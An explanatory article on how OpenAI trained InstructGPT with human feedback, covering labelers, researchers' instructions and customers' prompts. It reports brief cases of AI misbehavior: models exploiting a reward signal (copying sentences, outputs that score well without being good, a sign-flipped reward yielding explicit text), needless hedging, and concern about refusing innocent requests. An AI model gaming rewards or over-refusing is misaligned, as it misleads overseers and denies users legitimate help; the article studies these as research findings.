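# Whose preferences InstructGPT was aligned to: contract labelers, researchers and API customers

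## How InstructGPT was trained and where people influenced it

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, made in 2021 and 2022 by further training its earlier model GPT-3 on human judgments. A language model is a program that takes in some text, called the prompt, and produces words that could plausibly come next. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to do this on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the internet. It sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), a service that lets a customer's software send prompts to the model and receive text back. Many customers built products on the API, and the people who used those products were the API's end users.

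*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the main account of how InstructGPT was trained. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from people's judgments.

### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

A language model can continue a request plausibly without answering it. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Jan Leike, who headed its alignment research, gave reporters the example of asking the model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw",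 and added that they then sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

According to Leike, GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt came from a random webpage, where such a line could easily belong to a list of exercises. The model was doing what it had been trained to do, which was to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Ouyang and colleagues call this objective "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Customers who had learned the skill could get around the problem by placing a few worked examples before their request, so that the most likely continuation was another answer.

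OpenAI had a commercial motive for removing the difficulty, since the API was its only commercial product at the time. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* that the safer and more aligned models were doing better in the market. He also gave a longer-term motive, saying that alignment matters more as AI systems become more powerful. He defined its goal as producing AI systems that do what "we" want them to do, but didn't specify who "we" are.

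OpenAI released the first instruct model to API customers as a beta in January 2021. On 27 January 2022, it made InstructGPT the default on the API, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers could still choose GPT-3. VentureBeat reported that about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT by then. OpenAI posted the research paper on its own site the day of the announcement and on a public preprint server on 4 March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues presented a peer-reviewed version at NeurIPS later that year.

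The models on the API differed slightly from those in the paper. According to a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, the company trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different training method". What the paper reports about the people who supplied the data therefore applies to both, but its description of the last training step may not apply to the models customers used in January 2022.

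### The three training steps

OpenAI hired about forty contractors, known as labelers, to write example answers and rank model outputs. The prompts came from both the labelers and API customers. The table gives the size of each training set, as reported by Ouyang and colleagues.

| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote or judged the answers | Who set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
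| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Labelers 11,295; customers 1,430 | Labelers wrote model answers | Researchers, in written instructions |
| Comparisons and reward model | 33,207 | Labelers 6,623; customers 26,584 | Labelers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt | Researchers, in written instructions |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | Customers only | The reward model scored each output | Researchers, in the training settings |

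**Demonstrations.** Labelers wrote a large share of the prompts at this step because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which handled them badly. OpenAI needed such instructions to train a model that handled them well, so the researchers asked the labelers to invent them. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, as varied as the labelers could make them. Others consisted of an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets paired with the sentiment each expressed. A third group was based on uses that people had described when they applied for access to the API. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first rewrote the applications as vague, high-level tasks. What customers hoped to do with the API therefore influenced even the earliest model, but indirectly.

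The figure of 11,295 somewhat overstates how many tasks the labelers thought up, because the researchers made several training prompts from a single instruction by attaching different sets of examples to it. Once the first instruct model was in beta, OpenAI also drew on prompts that customers had entered in the Playground, a web interface for trying out models. A notice there warned customers that their prompts could be used as training data. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' finished products.

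A labeler then wrote a demonstration for each prompt, showing the answer a good model should give. The researchers told labelers to try to infer what the prompt's author had intended, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers influenced the model most directly at this step, because they chose the content, tone and length of the answers. The demonstrations were usually short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labeler-written prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

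In the next step, which produced data for the reward model, labelers mostly judged text that models had written. A labeler saw one prompt with four to nine outputs, rated each output from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, with one output judged better than the other, and discarded ties. Four outputs yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six, so the pairs outnumbered the prompts by roughly ten to one.

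The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any output a single score. The gap between two outputs' scores predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one to the other. The researchers also used these scores to choose the final version of the SFT model from the previous step, even though further training had already made that version worse at predicting demonstrations held out from training.

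Customers wrote four fifths of the prompts in this data but never saw the competing outputs or chose among them. Labelers did, based only on the text of the prompt, and they had to follow the researchers' instructions rather than their own taste. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations.

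The last step was reinforcement learning with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each cycle, the model answers a randomly drawn customer prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this cycle 256,000 times, about eight times for each prompt. The customers' prompts determined what the model practised on. No labeler read the answers, but the labelers' earlier rankings had been used to train the reward model and so determined which answers scored well.

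The researchers also influenced this stage by choosing its settings. They subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from the SFT model, because a model trained too hard against a reward model can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good. The penalty also lets the demonstrations keep some influence on the model's behavior throughout training. The researchers mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text because PPO alone had made the model worse on several public language benchmarks. Collecting comparisons and running PPO can be repeated indefinitely, with labelers ranking the outputs of each improved model, but in practice most of the comparisons were of outputs from SFT models.

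Labelers also evaluated the finished model. On prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training, they preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and about 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These margins are large, but they reflect only the labelers' preferences, because the customers who had sent the prompts didn't rate the outputs. Leike told VentureBeat that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and the share of traffic also suggests this. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had piloted the model with selected customers.

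### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

Ouyang and colleagues say they want a model that acts on the user's intention, but they train it on labelers' preferences, and people discussing alignment often refer to human values. Intentions, preferences and values are different things, as Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which the InstructGPT paper cites.

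An instruction is what a person literally tells the system to do. Gabriel's cautionary case is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got precisely that. An intention is what the person meant by the instruction, and grasping it takes a good deal of knowledge about language and about how people live. A preference is a ranking: the person would rather have this than that. Gabriel considers the preferences that people's behavior reveals and also those they would have if they were rational and well informed, and the two can differ, since people choose badly when they know too little. Values, finally, concern what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. A system aligned with values would do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. (Gabriel treats a person's interests, what is objectively best for them, as a further possibility.)

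Suppose a parent types the request about the Moon landing. The instruction is the text of the request. The intention is presumably to get a short, true account that a small child can follow, though the parent didn't explicitly ask for brevity or truth. If the parent sees two such accounts, one about the rocket and one about the astronauts, and likes the second better, that is a preference. Whether it is acceptable to tell a child something false because it is simpler is a question of values, and two parents with the same intention could disagree about it.

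InstructGPT's results show that a model can follow instructions well and still produce text that conflicts with most people's values. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. It was following the instruction, and very likely the intention behind it, better than GPT-3 did. Preferences are no safer a guide, since, as Gabriel points out, some are malicious and some harm the person who has them.

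According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), work on alignment still rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. The paper's example is the popular goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI, which OpenAI's researchers also adopted for InstructGPT: helpfulness presumably concerns usefulness to someone, harmlessness concerns norms, and honesty falls somewhere between.

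To train InstructGPT, a labeler read an instruction typed by a customer, guessed the intention behind it, and used that guess to rank several outputs. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to "the inferred user intention for simplicity", and they concede that the inference could be wrong because the labelers had not written the prompts. The values behind a ranking might be the labeler's own or might come from the written rules, and it is impossible to tell which from the ranking.

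Gabriel's definitions of alignment mainly concern one person and one machine: the agent does what that person instructs, intends or prefers. In the training of InstructGPT, one person gave the instruction, another stated the preference, and a third had written the rules for stating it. How to treat the labelers' judgments is also unsettled. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes cases in which labelers only extend the designers' views from cases in which they supply independent evidence. According to the InstructGPT paper, the model is aligned to a specific group of people rather than to humanity at large. The candidates are the labelers who wrote and ranked the answers, the OpenAI researchers who instructed them, and the API customers whose prompts set the tasks.

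## The contractors: how they were hired, screened and paid, and who they were

OpenAI hired some of its labelers itself, as freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with labeled data, recruited the others. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, an article on Scale AI's website, calls the people from Scale "specialized labelers". They presumably specialized in labeling itself, since Andresen also says that none of the labelers were programmers.

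OpenAI had recruited labelers in much the same way before. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), several of the same researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through a paid trial on a shared set of comparisons. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

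Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the InstructGPT labeling team to about forty people because it is easier to stay in close touch with a few contractors who do the task full-time. In the summarization project, researchers had stayed in touch through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about points of disagreement, which would have been hard to keep up with several hundred part-time workers. A small team also gave each person's judgment more weight. If forty labelers had shared the reward model's training prompts equally, each would have ranked the outputs for about 830 of them. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one labeler.

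The paper's acknowledgments list the labelers by name in forty entries, but one name appears twice, which leaves thirty-nine people. It is unclear whether they include the separate group of held-out labelers, who came from the same vendors but took no screening test, produced no training data and only judged the finished models.

### The screening test

Labelers on the summarization project judged only summaries, but API customers could ask for anything, and some of their prompts dealt with controversial or distressing subjects. Ouyang and colleagues assessed a pool of candidates in four ways to find labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs.

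In one screening task, candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and outputs that the researchers had put together. Some of the text could provoke strong negative feelings because it was, for example, toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. The researchers labeled the set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also ranked several model outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Finally, candidates wrote demonstrations for a small set of sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced answer. The researchers rated each demonstration from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's ratings.

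The remaining criterion was the candidates' own assessment of their ability to identify sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many different groups, but for legal reasons they couldn't choose contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, they asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" This was a rather weak substitute, because a candidate could feel comfortable judging speech about a group without belonging to it or being any good at the task, and the researchers describe no check on the answers.

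Ouyang and colleagues used what they call soft cutoffs: 75 percent agreement with the researchers on flagging, 75 percent on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. Working from anonymized data, they picked people who did well on all four criteria, and they acknowledge that the final choice was subjective. The two 75 percent cutoffs may not be equally demanding, because someone who guesses which of two outputs is better will agree with a researcher about half the time, while someone who flags nothing will agree with the researchers on every text they considered harmless, which could be most of the set.

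Candidates score higher on the flagging and ranking tasks when they judge as the researchers do. Suppose a customer asks about abortion, and one output takes a side while another lists the arguments on both. If the researchers prefer the list, a candidate who prefers the direct answer loses a point, just as one who misread the prompt would. The test therefore removes careless people, which was no doubt a large part of its purpose, but also careful people who disagree with the researchers. The demonstration task has a similar but less direct effect, because the researchers graded the answers by their own standards.

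It is hard to say how far the test narrowed the range of opinion, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates took it or how many failed. The 75 percent bar for rankings looks high. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, so a labeler who reached 75 percent there would have matched the researchers about as well as they matched one another. Ranking answers to customers' prompts may be easier or harder than comparing summaries, however. The unscreened held-out labelers agreed among themselves slightly more often than the screened training labelers did, so screening evidently didn't produce an unusually uniform group. It could still have produced one whose average opinion was closer to the researchers' own, which agreement among labelers doesn't measure.

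The emphasis on sensitive text is also a little odd, since labelers later marked only about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts and about 1 percent of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, though they didn't annotate every prompt for this. The ranking task was probably the screening criterion that mattered most for the model's everyday behavior, because it used ordinary customer prompts.

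Unlike OpenAI, the AI company Anthropic did not filter its workers on agreement in 2022, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers have published about their training. Anthropic hired workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and chose the most prolific. It also largely let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless.

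OpenAI's summarization project produced some evidence that labelers' agreement with the researchers matters less for quality than one might expect. Excluding data from labelers who agreed less often did not improve the reward model. But those labelers had already passed a minimum threshold, so the result doesn't show that screening was unnecessary.

### The nineteen people who answered the survey

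The researchers sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves, and 19 people responded. Ouyang and colleagues report the results as percentages, which can obscure how small the group was, so the table converts them to numbers of people.

| Question | Number of people giving each answer |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male 9; female 8; nonbinary or other 1 |
| Nationality | Filipino 4; Bangladeshi 4; American 3; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 1 each |
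| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 10; White 6; Latinx 3; Black 2; East Asian 1 |
| Age | 18–24: 5; 25–34: 9; 35–44: 2; 45–54: 2; 55–64: 1 |
| Highest education | High school 2; undergraduate degree 10; master's degree 7 |

One of the 19 respondents seems to have skipped the questions on gender and nationality. The paper reports that 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Those percentages fit four, four and three people out of 18, but no whole numbers out of 19. Another seven people were each the only one of their nationality, which brings the total to 18. (One in 18 is 5.6 percent, which the paper prints as 5.) The ethnicity answers add up to 22, so people could evidently choose more than one.

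Of the 19 respondents to the InstructGPT survey, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a degree, though none had a doctorate. Few were American. The share of Americans was much higher in the corresponding survey for the summarization project, published less than two years earlier, where the percentages fit nine Americans and six Filipinos among 20 answers.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly coming from the United States or Southeast Asia. This matches the survey only if "Southeast Asia" includes Bangladesh, which usually counts as South Asia. Three Americans and four Filipinos make seven out of 18, and the four Bangladeshis bring the total to eleven. When asked about ethnicity, ten people called themselves Southeast Asian, more than twice the number of Filipinos. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so the Bangladeshis presumably chose Southeast Asian as the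 nearest option.

Later papers have read more into these figures than they can support. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals make up 50 percent of all OpenAI's crowd workers, a number they take from another paper. In the survey, they were eight of the 18 people who chose to answer, or 44 percent, and those people worked on a single project. Chalkidis writes that the labelers were "based predominately in SE Asia (53%) and U.S (17%)", but 53 percent is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and 17 percent is the share with American nationality. None of the published questions was about where people lived. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values the method conveys, gives the nationalities correctly, at 22 percent each for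 Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

Even the correct percentages are weak evidence about the whole team. If the 18 people who gave a nationality all belonged to a team of 40, the other 22 did not give one. Filipinos and Bangladeshis together could have made up anywhere from 20 percent of the team, if none of the 22 came from either country, to 75 percent, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey rules out very little between them.

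A head count also leaves out how much work each person did. A labeler who worked full-time for months would have influenced the reward model far more than one who left after a few weeks, and Ouyang and colleagues don't break down the rankings by labeler or nationality. The survey is enough to show that the labelers were not a cross-section of the people who would use the model, as the researchers concede, but it can't show which labelers' views had the most influence.

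### Working conditions and pay

The labelers received a survey about the job along with the questions about themselves. All 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Eighteen found the task enjoyable and engaging, and 17 thought the pay was fair. All agreed that they were glad to have done the work, 15 of them strongly. They were divided only on whether the task was repetitive. Six agreed that it was, seven disagreed and six were undecided.

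These results are very good, perhaps suspiciously so. The researchers asking the questions had also selected the labelers and could presumably decide whether to keep them. About half of the team of forty didn't respond, and those who had disliked the job and left were probably less likely to do so. Anonymity offers little protection in such a small group, because a researcher who saw both sets of answers side by side might have recognized the only Zimbabwean or the only Uruguayan. In the summarization project, the researchers had made clear that answers to their demographic survey would not affect hiring or firing, but Ouyang and colleagues mention no such assurance. Labelers can also all find the instructions clear and still apply them differently, as their frequent disagreements over rankings show.

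Ouyang and colleagues don't report what they paid, so it is hard to know what "fair" pay meant. The nearest figure comes from NBC News, which reported in May 2023 that OpenAI paid contractors who labeled data as little as $15 an hour. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* repeated the figure. The InstructGPT paper thanks Alexej Savreux, one of the contractors NBC News quoted, among its labelers, so the story covers at least one of the same people. Not every InstructGPT labeler necessarily earned $15, since the report appeared more than a year after the model's release and pay may have differed by country or between Upwork and Scale AI.

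In its summarization project, OpenAI paid labelers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This removed the incentive to rush that a fixed sum per comparison would have created, although the researchers also set a minimum speed. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether they kept this arrangement for InstructGPT, but they do list the work being a paid job among the influences on the labelers' preferences. A contractor who wants to keep the job has a reason to rank outputs as the client would, even when the contractor's own taste differs.

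Pay for such work now varies more widely. A freelance journalist who started working in 2024 for Outlier, a platform through which Scale AI hires people to rate chatbot responses, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects there paid between $17 and $20 an hour. OpenAI has also sought people with particular occupations. According to a 2026 Business Insider report quoted in BeSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, freelancers on one such project, run by the labeling company Handshake AI, earned at least $50 an hour for creating material about fields such as agriculture and commercial flying. It is less clear who these workers are than it was for InstructGPT. Chalkidis found no further information about how labelers were hired or selected in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and later models up to GPT-5 in August 2025.

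### The separate work in Kenya

People often confuse the InstructGPT labelers with a group of workers in Kenya who labeled toxic text for OpenAI. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time magazine investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with staff in Kenya. Around three dozen workers there read and labeled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

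OpenAI wanted these labels to train a detector that recognizes toxic text. It later built the detector into ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to catch such text before it reached the user. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this and said the work had also helped remove toxic material from training data. Such a detector can block an answer, but it doesn't teach a model which of two harmless answers is better. Perrigo doesn't report that Sama's workers supplied any of InstructGPT's demonstrations or rankings.

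Sama's work also differed from the InstructGPT labeling in its dates and workers. Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, more than a month after InstructGPT became the default on the API. Ouyang and colleagues name Upwork and Scale AI as the sources of their labelers and don't mention Sama, and nobody who answered their labeler survey gave Kenyan as their nationality.

Conditions at Sama were much worse than those described in the InstructGPT survey. Perrigo found that workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that the counseling on offer was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed much of this. It said workers were expected to label 70 passages a shift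 and earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered costs such as infrastructure and supervisors, and that workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

The two groups are easy to confuse because they had about the same number of people, labeled text for OpenAI at around the same time, and both contributed to ChatGPT, whose direct predecessor was InstructGPT. Press coverage has added to the confusion by using "training" for both kinds of work. For example, TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes Richard Mathenge, who led a team in Nairobi that labeled explicit content, as having trained OpenAI's GPT model. That is loosely true, but a reader could easily conclude that workers in Kenya had ranked the model's answers.

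In both jobs, workers referred hard cases to OpenAI's researchers. A Sama worker reading a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous asked them whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

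## The researchers: written instructions and daily guidance

OpenAI's researchers gave InstructGPT's labelers detailed written instructions, which they kept revising, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI had adopted this close supervision after a 2019 project in which it left labeler supervision to Scale AI and ended up with a model that did something the researchers hadn't wanted.

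### The summaries that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Their software sent Scale a text with four summaries, and Scale returned a labeler's choice of the best one. To explain the task, the researchers supplied a few lines of instructions and about a hundred comparisons they had made themselves. According to the instructions, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post.

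After training on 60,000 of these judgments, the model copied whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. When they checked 30 of the model's summaries from each of two sources, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for GPT-2 without this training. But this doesn't explain why labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a summary written by a person. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying, which is much quicker than checking a paraphrase for errors.

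Scale handled quality control, and its method could easily have missed a preference for copied sentences. A small number of trusted labelers learned the task from the researchers' instructions, and Scale tested its freelancers on cases where those labelers agreed. If the trusted labelers liked copied sentences, freelancers who also liked them would have passed. The researchers were also training the model while judgments were coming in, so by the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

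OpenAI changed the arrangement for its next summarization project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers aimed for summaries that they themselves would judge to be as good as possible, and they hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They first compared many summaries, then had a few labelers do the same and discussed the disagreements. After that, they wrote instructions for a larger group.

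During their paid trial, new labelers learned immediately after some comparisons which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons came from a pool that other labelers also judged, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the labelers involved. Labelers and researchers could also discuss difficult cases in the chat room, during office hours and on video calls. The researchers collected judgments in large batches, which gave them more time to check the work before using it.

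The written instructions for this project listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly from most to least important: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers told labelers that there were no firm rules for weighing them against each other, and that labelers would learn how to do so "through practice and feedback on our website". Labelers therefore learned part of the standard, which was never written down, by being corrected.

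The new labelers gave low ratings to summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts. For news articles, however, they still preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summaries. This time the researchers checked the ratings themselves and generally agreed with them. The labelers of 2019 may therefore have been less mistaken than they seemed, at least about news, where the human-written summaries had originally been bullet points and were rather poor.

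### What the instructions asked for

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the onboarding, the chat room and the detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues changed the instructions when labelers found them confusing or when the researchers had a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure. They published the version for the final evaluations. The paper's online repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to those instructions and to a separate set for judging toxic text, but not to the instructions for labeling the training data. Most of what is known about the training version comes from remarks in the paper.

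In the published version, labelers had to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The output follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answering the question the user meant to ask; writing clearly and without rambling; not assuming that "football" means American football |
| Truthful | The output is accurate and doesn't mislead | Adding no invented details to a summary; correcting a false premise, such as that Hillary Clinton went to jail |
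| Harmless | The output doesn't harm people, property, the environment, or institutions and resources that people need | Treating people with respect; giving no bad real-world advice; not promoting illegal activity; including sexual or violent content only if the user asks for it |

Much of this is ordinary advice on good writing. Few labelers would have objected to the rule that a model answering an email politely shouldn't invent an excuse about being busy this week, but may make things up in a letter to Socrates. Other lines settle questions on which people disagree. Allowing sexual or violent content on request is a decision about values, and labelers with stricter views had to set them aside. The line about illegal activity doesn't specify which country's laws apply, so labelers had to ask or guess. Those who answered OpenAI's survey came from ten countries.

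The researchers also influenced the judgments through the design of the labeling website. Before ranking the outputs for a prompt, a labeler answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or expressed a moral judgment. The reward model learned only from the rankings, so these answers didn't affect it directly. They may have affected it indirectly, because a labeler who has just marked an output as moralizing is more likely to have this in mind when ranking it.

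Earlier in the project, the researchers asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. An insulting paragraph could do harm if a chatbot sent it to a customer, but it could be useful to someone training a program to detect insults. Labelers couldn't tell how the text would be used, especially because the prompts came from the Playground rather than from finished products.

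The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained sexual content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labelers could answer most of these from the text alone. The change also meant that the researchers, rather than the labelers, decided which features counted as signs of harm. Labelers still had to speculate when two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, because the final instructions told them to consider which one was more likely to harm an end user.

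### Choosing between a helpful answer and a safe one

When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted in the final evaluations, the researchers told labelers to normally give the higher rating to the more truthful and harmless output. Labelers should rate the more helpful output higher only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

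Suppose a user asks for ideas for a ten-year-old's space-themed birthday party. One output describes six games in detail and lists the materials, but wrongly mentions in passing that Saturn is the only planet with rings. (Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune also have them.) The other output suggests only playing space games and serving space-themed food, which is accurate but not very useful. The first output is much more helpful, its error is small, and the stakes are low. It meets all three conditions, so a labeler should prefer it.

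Suppose the user has sprained an ankle and asks what to do. One output gives a plan for the first few days and lists the signs of a broken bone, but recommends icing the ankle for thirty minutes at a time, when the usual advice is no more than about twenty. The other says only to rest the ankle and see a doctor if it doesn't improve. The first output is again much more helpful and only slightly less safe, but the third condition fails because this is medical advice, so the labeler should prefer the second.

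That outcome is debatable, because the user might be better off with the detailed answer. Someone who reads about the signs of a broken bone may get to a hospital sooner, and ten extra minutes of ice will probably do little damage. A labeler could argue that the short answer is more harmful because it leaves those signs out, and the rule would then favor the detailed one. The result also depends on whether the labeler notices the error. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, but labelers may not always realize that they lack it.

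For borderline cases, the researchers told labelers to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This guiding principle brings back the labeler's own taste, which the rest of the instructions are meant to restrain. It also limits that taste, because people expect customer assistants to be polite, careful and rather bland. A labeler following it might underrate a frightening murder scene that a novelist had asked for. If labelers still couldn't decide, they could mark outputs as tied, and the researchers ended the rule by telling them to use their best judgment.

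### Opposite priorities in training and evaluation

The trade-off rule applied only to the final evaluations. When labelers ranked answers for the training data, they put helpfulness first, so they would have ranked the detailed advice on the sprained ankle first, and the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly. The same labelers would have had to rank that advice second in the evaluation.

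Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the evaluations, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these are "what we really care about". They had practical reasons for not training the model that way. A model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse a request, and the researchers hadn't yet decided when it should. Customers would probably need to adjust what the model refuses, because some of their products carry more risk than others. A model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left these problems for later work.

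The published instructions are therefore a poor guide to what InstructGPT learned. They put safety ahead of usefulness, but they were not the rules behind the training data, and OpenAI trained the model to put usefulness first. The model's behavior fits that training. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually follows the user's instruction even if this could lead to harm.

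The reversal also makes the evaluation results a bit more convincing. If labelers had judged the finished model by the priorities they used in training, their strong preference for it over GPT-3 could have meant little more than that the model had learned to satisfy those priorities. But the reversal probably changed the outcome of only a minority of comparisons, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and an output that is better in every respect wins whichever criterion comes first. The researchers don't report how many rankings would have changed under the other priorities.

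The cases in which helpfulness and safety conflict show most clearly whose preferences InstructGPT learned. The same team labeled the training data and carried out the main evaluations, and the researchers asked them to put one criterion first during labeling and the other first during evaluation. In these cases, a labeler who followed the instructions was recording the researchers' priorities at the time. When two outputs differed only in style or clarity, the order of the criteria didn't matter, and labelers had much more room to apply their own views.

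### How a written rule reached the model

Ouyang and colleagues think InstructGPT's habit of hedging came partly from their own instructions. When they asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball and the distance between the two objects. It mentioned some likely outcomes only at the end, including that the cannonball would completely obliterate the pumpkin. The researchers thought that the pumpkin would probably explode and that the model should have given a direct answer.

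The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of what one knows. This is sensible advice for a question with no settled answer. But labelers may have started, without anyone intending it, to prefer cautious outputs in general, even for easy questions. The reward model would then have learned to score cautious wording higher, and reinforcement learning would have made the model use it more often.

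The explanation is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues present it only as a suspicion. They chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, and they don't report how often the model hedged needlessly. Labelers may also have liked long, careful-looking answers without any encouragement. To separate these causes, the researchers could have had labelers rank the same outputs with and without the advice on humility, then trained a model on each set of rankings. They report no such experiment, and say more study is needed of how different instructions affect labelers and models.

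The published excerpt doesn't mention epistemic humility, and the researchers use it to warn against one kind of hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output shouldn't say that this is "not totally clear". The researchers may have added the warning after noticing that the model tended to hedge, but the paper doesn't date the revisions.

An accident in the 2019 project is stronger evidence that a single line of instructions can affect a model's behavior. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. They told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the outputs labelers would have rated worst. The error also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text remained fluent.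 The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run that is going wrong, just as Toyota workers can pull a cord to halt production. The labelers' influence was limited because they could rate outputs, but only the researchers could stop the training.

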